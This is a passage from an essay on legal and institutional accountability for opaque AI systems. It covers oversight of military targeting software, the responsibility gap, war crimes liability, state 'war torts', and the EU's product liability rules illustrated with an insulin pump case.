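Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk national security AI, ban AI from nuclear command and control, create a joint committee on AI, and require reports to Congress like those on covert action. Patel supports reporting but asks what would trigger it. Each covert operation is a separate event, but targeting software may run all day and produce thousands of outputs. She also doubts that legislators and their staff have the expertise to evaluate the information.

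One answer is to base the trigger on harm. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Legislators could apply such a rule without first deciding which of a system's outputs mattered. But pausing all of Maven during a war could endanger soldiers and civilians who depend on it, and an enemy could try to provoke a pause. A narrower rule could suspend only targets with the same weakness that led to the harm. After Minab, it would have covered every site whose file carried a warning about old intelligence.

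Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for internal overseers and let them report directly to its committees. She also supports an expert board with access to classified information. She cites the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance as evidence that partial disclosure is possible. Congress required the government to review that court's important opinions for release, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some secret programmes work. The senators similarly asked for the full report on Minab to go to Congress and an unclassified version to everyone else. The unclassified version could describe the disconnected databases and the ignored warnings without revealing how the US watches Iranian bases, though the Pentagon might reasonably withhold which other files are out of date while the war continues.

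In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan proposes repeated legal reviews signed by legal, technical and operational authorities, and logs that link each decision to an identifiable person. Tamper-resistant records would make it harder to change the account of events after an accident. Such records alone would not have prevented the strike on Minab, since the system had already issued a warning.

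A stronger safeguard would block the software from adding a target with outdated intelligence until somebody rechecked it or signed an override with reasons. The software could automatically send copies of the overrides to an inspector outside the chain of command. A commander in a hurry might still sign hundreds of them, but the inspector would see the number rising before the first missile was fired and could ask why without understanding the model.

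## Legal responsibility when no one can explain what happened

An inspector who notices a careless override may be able to stop a strike. Once someone has been killed or injured, people can only demand that somebody be held legally responsible. Courts usually have to decide who did what, what they knew and whether they caused the harm, and an opaque system can make all of this hard to prove.

### The responsibility gap

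In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly answer. He starts with a candle. If a man burns down his house while using one properly, he is responsible, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Instructions, even unwritten ones, transfer control from the maker to the user by telling him what to expect. Machines that learn disturb this arrangement:

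1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose to act differently.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules by which it acts.
3. Neither its maker nor its user can then predict or control everything it does.
4. So it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save battery power, and then runs into a child. The maker did not program the gallop and the parents did not choose it. He thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

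Matthias concludes too quickly that makers are not responsible for behaviour they cannot predict. A maker who cannot predict that a robot will gallop can still foresee that a robot free to change its gait might hit someone, and can limit its speed. Matthias concedes that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of its dangers. He dismisses statistics because a good average does not guarantee that a particular lift will work, but people are often held responsible for risks they know only as averages, such as the risk of speeding past a school. His argument also applies less well to a network whose weights stay fixed between updates, because developers can test the version in use.

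In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms.

1. A way of fighting is permissible only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army about the risk, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
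3. The commanding officer cannot, because the machine chose the target and her orders did not determine its choice.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them. He accepts that commanders answer for existing weapons that sometimes go astray, as they do for artillery shells. His argument therefore concerns machines that make decisions in a stronger sense, and he leaves open how much autonomy that takes. A detector that mistakes a tractor for a tank seems closer to the artillery shell.

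Sparrow's first premise is that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. This matters for simpler systems too, because an army that relies on an opaque targeting system may be able to name the responsible officer but not give the relatives a reason.

### Someone chose to use the machine

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "fatalists", who think nobody can close the responsibility gap, from "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. One deflationary reply is that a person always decides to switch the machine on. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander in Sparrow's example had that choice and could foresee that an autonomous weapon might make mistakes, so she is open to moral blame.

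This makes her responsible for taking a risk, but the blame she deserves depends on how large the risk is. An officer who has read that a weapon picks the wrong target once in 10,000 uses makes a very different decision from one who has read that it does so once in ten uses. The reply therefore works best when commanders receive honest test results.

West (2024), a law professor and former Canadian officer, considers fears of an accountability gap "overblown" in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, because commanders and states already have to answer for the weapons they use. West lists what a commander must know before relying on AI, including how well the system tells fighters from civilians, how it treats ambiguous targets and how often its data are updated. The last of these would have been an important question before the strike on the school in Minab.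 None of this requires explaining a particular output.

Institutions could also assign responsibility beforehand. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. For example, a defence minister could sign for a type of munition and promise to resign if it killed civilians unlawfully. This reduces the unfairness that worries Sparrow, because the minister volunteered. But a criminal court should not convict someone merely for volunteering, so the idea suits resignations and public apologies better than prison sentences.

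### War crimes and the mental element

Suppose the autonomous munition that mistook a civilian weather radar for an air-defence radar also killed four airport workers. To convict the officer who launched it of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove her state of mind as well as her part in the attack. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and the court's judges have read this as excluding recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Other courts have accepted recklessness as sufficient for some war crimes.

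The officer meant to destroy an enemy radar. If nobody knows what triggered the mistake, it is hard to prove that she expected it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that proof is especially hard when a weapon behaves unpredictably because it has learned something new, misread its sensors or broken down. Accepting a weaker form of intent, such as knowingly taking the risk that civilians will die, might not help much. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Marta Bo found that most cases in which people work with autonomous targeting would not meet even this standard, partly because the technology changes what they know about the risks.

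In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) warns that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argues that nobody can or should be criminally liable in such a case. This is right, because convicting an officer for a mistake she could not foresee would only add another injustice.

Many cases will be easier. If the officer read in a test report that the munition confuses weather radars with military ones, and launched it near an airport anyway, the prosecutor has good evidence of what she knew and does not need to explain the network.

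The officer might also have watched the munition turn towards the airport and failed to call it off. Whether that is a crime can depend on how the law defines the offence. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that a person seems to be liable for committing a crime by doing nothing only if the crime is defined by its result. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks by the death or serious injury they cause, but the International Criminal Court's statute defines them by conduct, such as directing an attack against civilians. The officer's failure to act could therefore be a crime under the Protocol's definition but not under the statute's.

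Gaps in legal responsibility also exist without AI, since a soldier who honestly mistakes a bus for a troop carrier usually commits no war crime. In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes that such gaps are inevitable, with or without AI. States could narrow them by making gross negligence in an attack a crime, though *War Torts* has a section on the problems with criminalising negligence.

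Commanders are also responsible for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and did not prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that this rule could never apply to a fully autonomous weapon, because a robot has no mental state and so cannot commit the underlying crime.

West replies that liability depends on the commander's own conduct: whether she reasonably understood the weapon, used it as intended and within the law, and responded properly when it went wrong. In West's view, if she failed in any of this and a war crime followed, she is liable. This describes a commander's duties well, but it doesn't fully answer Human Rights Watch. If nobody intended the deaths at the airport, there may be no war crime for her to answer for. She can still face punishment under national military law for neglecting her duty, though it is usually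 less severe. West accepts that nobody is criminally liable for an unforeseeable software failure, and relies on state responsibility instead.

### The state and "war torts"

A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is always attributable to it, even if they exceed their orders, so the airport workers' families would not need to identify the officer at fault. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation. West adds that states must accept the risk of errors if they want the benefits of autonomous weapons.

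Opacity can still make a breach hard to prove. The attacking state can argue that its commander could not have expected or prevented the mistake, and that the attack was therefore lawful. It also holds most of the evidence. Victims' families usually need their own government to bring the claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

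Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on who was at fault. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* proposes a new branch of law to deal with such harm. It compares autonomous weapons to the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents led to modern tort law, the law of compensation for private wrongs. It defines war torts as serious violations of IHL that give rise to state responsibility, and argues that states should be strictly liable for them, meaning that a state would pay even if nobody was at fault.

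The proposal has since broadened. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm in war, however many civilians suffer, and proposes an international regime to fill this gap. Under the 2016 definition, the airport workers' families would still have to prove a serious violation. If the regime also covers lawful accidents, they would only have to prove that the attack killed their relatives, regardless of why the munition made its mistake.

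Such a regime would give states a financial reason to choose weapons that make fewer mistakes. But an enemy could hide among civilians partly to increase what the other side owes, and a state fighting for survival might not be able to pay. The larger problem is that states would have to agree to the regime, including those that expect to pay the most.

### Negligence

A civilian who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and that a breach of that duty caused her harm. Rethinking SLIC notes that tort law does not require the mental element of a crime and examines whether victims could use it against the makers of autonomous weapons.

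To prove negligence, the claimant must identify something a careful company would have done differently, such as testing a medical device on older patients, and show that this would have prevented her injury. With a neural network, even an honest developer who opens every file may not know whether another month of testing would have changed one particular output. A developer who did everything a competent developer does was not negligent, however bad the result. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) adds that national tort laws in the EU differ so much that similar claims can have very different outcomes.

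### Presumptions instead of explanations

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, without proof that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale.

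The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the directive gives her two kinds of help. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets, and to present it in a form that people can easily understand. The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

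- The company fails to disclose the evidence it owes.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Despite disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

According to the preamble of the Council of the EU (2024) text, a product that lacks legally required logging functions counts as breaking a safety rule. A company can therefore lose a case because of poor record-keeping, even if its product worked properly. The company can rebut any of the presumptions.

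Suppose a woman with diabetes uses a new insulin pump in which a neural network sets the dose. One night the pump gives her five units, although she usually needs three. Her blood sugar falls, she faints on the stairs and breaks her hip. The maker suggests that she entered a meal and then did not eat it. She denies this, and neither side can explain why the network set the dose at five.

Under the ordinary burden of proof, she has to convince the court that the pump was defective. National courts often require a high degree of probability, say 90%. Her expert can testify that the dose was unusual, but not that the network was at fault, so she loses.

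Under the directive, the case could go like this:

1. She submits her hospital records and the pump's dose history. The court finds her claim plausible and orders the maker to hand over its logs, test results and complaints from other users.
2. The records show 14 similar overdoses, all since a software update in the spring. Nobody can explain them, but the judge now thinks it 70% likely that the software is defective.
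3. She argues that further proof would be excessively difficult because it would require her to explain the inner workings of the network. The preamble makes clear that she does not have to explain the system, or even how its characteristics make the proof harder.
4. The court presumes the defect. Since too much insulin typically causes low blood sugar, it also presumes that the defect caused her collapse.
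5. The maker can still win by disproving this, for instance with a log entry for the meal. If it has no such evidence, it pays.

The directive sets no percentages, but if "likely" means more than 50%, the results would be:

| How likely the judge thinks a defect is | Ordinary burden, with a 90% standard | Presumption for complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | She loses | She loses |
| 70% | She loses | She wins unless the maker rebuts the presumption |
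| 95% | She wins | She wins |

In the middle row, the network's opacity now hurts the company that chose to sell it, even though nobody understands the network any better. The company also gains a reason to keep good logs and look for explanations, because it may need them to defend itself. A claimant who can prove only that she was using the pump when she fainted still loses.

The maker also escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Even for an opaque network, this defence should usually fail if ordinary tests would have revealed the overdoses, since people can discover that a pump gives too much insulin without knowing why. Under the preamble, the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, whatever the company itself knew.

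A manufacturer is normally also not liable if the defect probably arose after the sale. But this defence does not cover software under the manufacturer's control, including updates and machine-learning algorithms. The maker of Matthias's robot dog therefore could not avoid liability just because the dog had learned to gallop in the child's home.

### What became of the AI Liability Directive

The product directive covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help CK or the bank's applicant. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money.

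The European Commission had proposed a second law in September 2022 for fault-based claims. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the law would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's fault caused the harm. Verfassungsblog explains that claimants would still have had to prove the other elements of their case. The proposal also excluded harm caused by a human assessment when the AI had only given advice. Companies could have used this exclusion to deny liability for scores that their staff almost always followed, though courts might have prevented that by relying on the SCHUFA judgment.

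In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. That spring, a parliamentary committee called the law premature and unnecessary. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025.

The European Parliament took up AI liability again on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens demanded new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, the Commission blamed national governments for the withdrawal and said existing laws cover some aspects of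 liability. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that its fines punish companies without compensating victims.

Benifei's point is correct, and it matters most for people the product directive does not cover. Someone who loses money because of an opaque system has to rely on contract law, data protection law or her country's tort law, and may have to prove fault without the help the proposal would have given her.

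### What strict liability leaves unmet

If the woman with the pump mainly wants her hospital bills paid, the presumption may be enough. But the directive does not make companies pay for every injury. Suppose a system misses two tumours in 100, while pathologists miss five. A court might decide that patients are not entitled to expect anything better, and those whose tumours the system missed would then get no compensation.

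Explanation would matter even less if companies had to pay for all harm, whether or not the system was defective. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. Verfassungsblog warns that this could be disproportionate for ordinary users. Strict liability could also discourage hospitals from using the better system, since they would have to pay for the two tumours it missed but not for every honest mistake by a pathologist.

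Money also does not satisfy everyone. *The Accountability Horizon* cites John Danaher's work on "retribution gaps", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. A payment cannot fill such a gap, and perhaps it should not be filled. An apology is easier to provide. The same overview cites Trystan Goetze's proposal that people can take responsibility for harm done by a machine they are morally entangled with, even if they were not at fault. The pump's designers could sincerely take responsibility in this way, but they could not tell the woman what they would change.

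Strict liability gives a company a reason to prevent accidents but does not make it find their cause. If compensation for the 14 overdoses costs the maker 1 million euros and finding the fault would cost 5 million, paying compensation is cheaper. A settlement may also keep other patients from learning about the problem. In aviation, independent investigators deal with this by looking for the cause of an accident separately from any claim for damages. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* calls for similar investigations for AI weapons, disclosure after strikes, and a treaty on liability.

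Strict liability has no ready equivalent in armed conflict. A pump that injures its user has failed, but civilian deaths don't necessarily show that a weapon has failed, because weapons are meant to destroy things and international humanitarian law permits some civilian deaths as a side effect. A pump manufacturer can also insure itself and add the cost to its prices, whereas the civilians a weapon puts at risk are not its maker's customers. They also rarely have access to a court that can order an army to disclose evidence. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. An American appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, mainly because US law bars suits over combat activities in wartime.

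International law offers one starting point. In a 1949 case about British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other side has exclusive control of the territory where the proof lies. But when Britain refused to produce its naval orders, citing secrecy, the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. A treaty on war torts could change this by letting a tribunal presume a violation whenever a state withholds its records of a strike.
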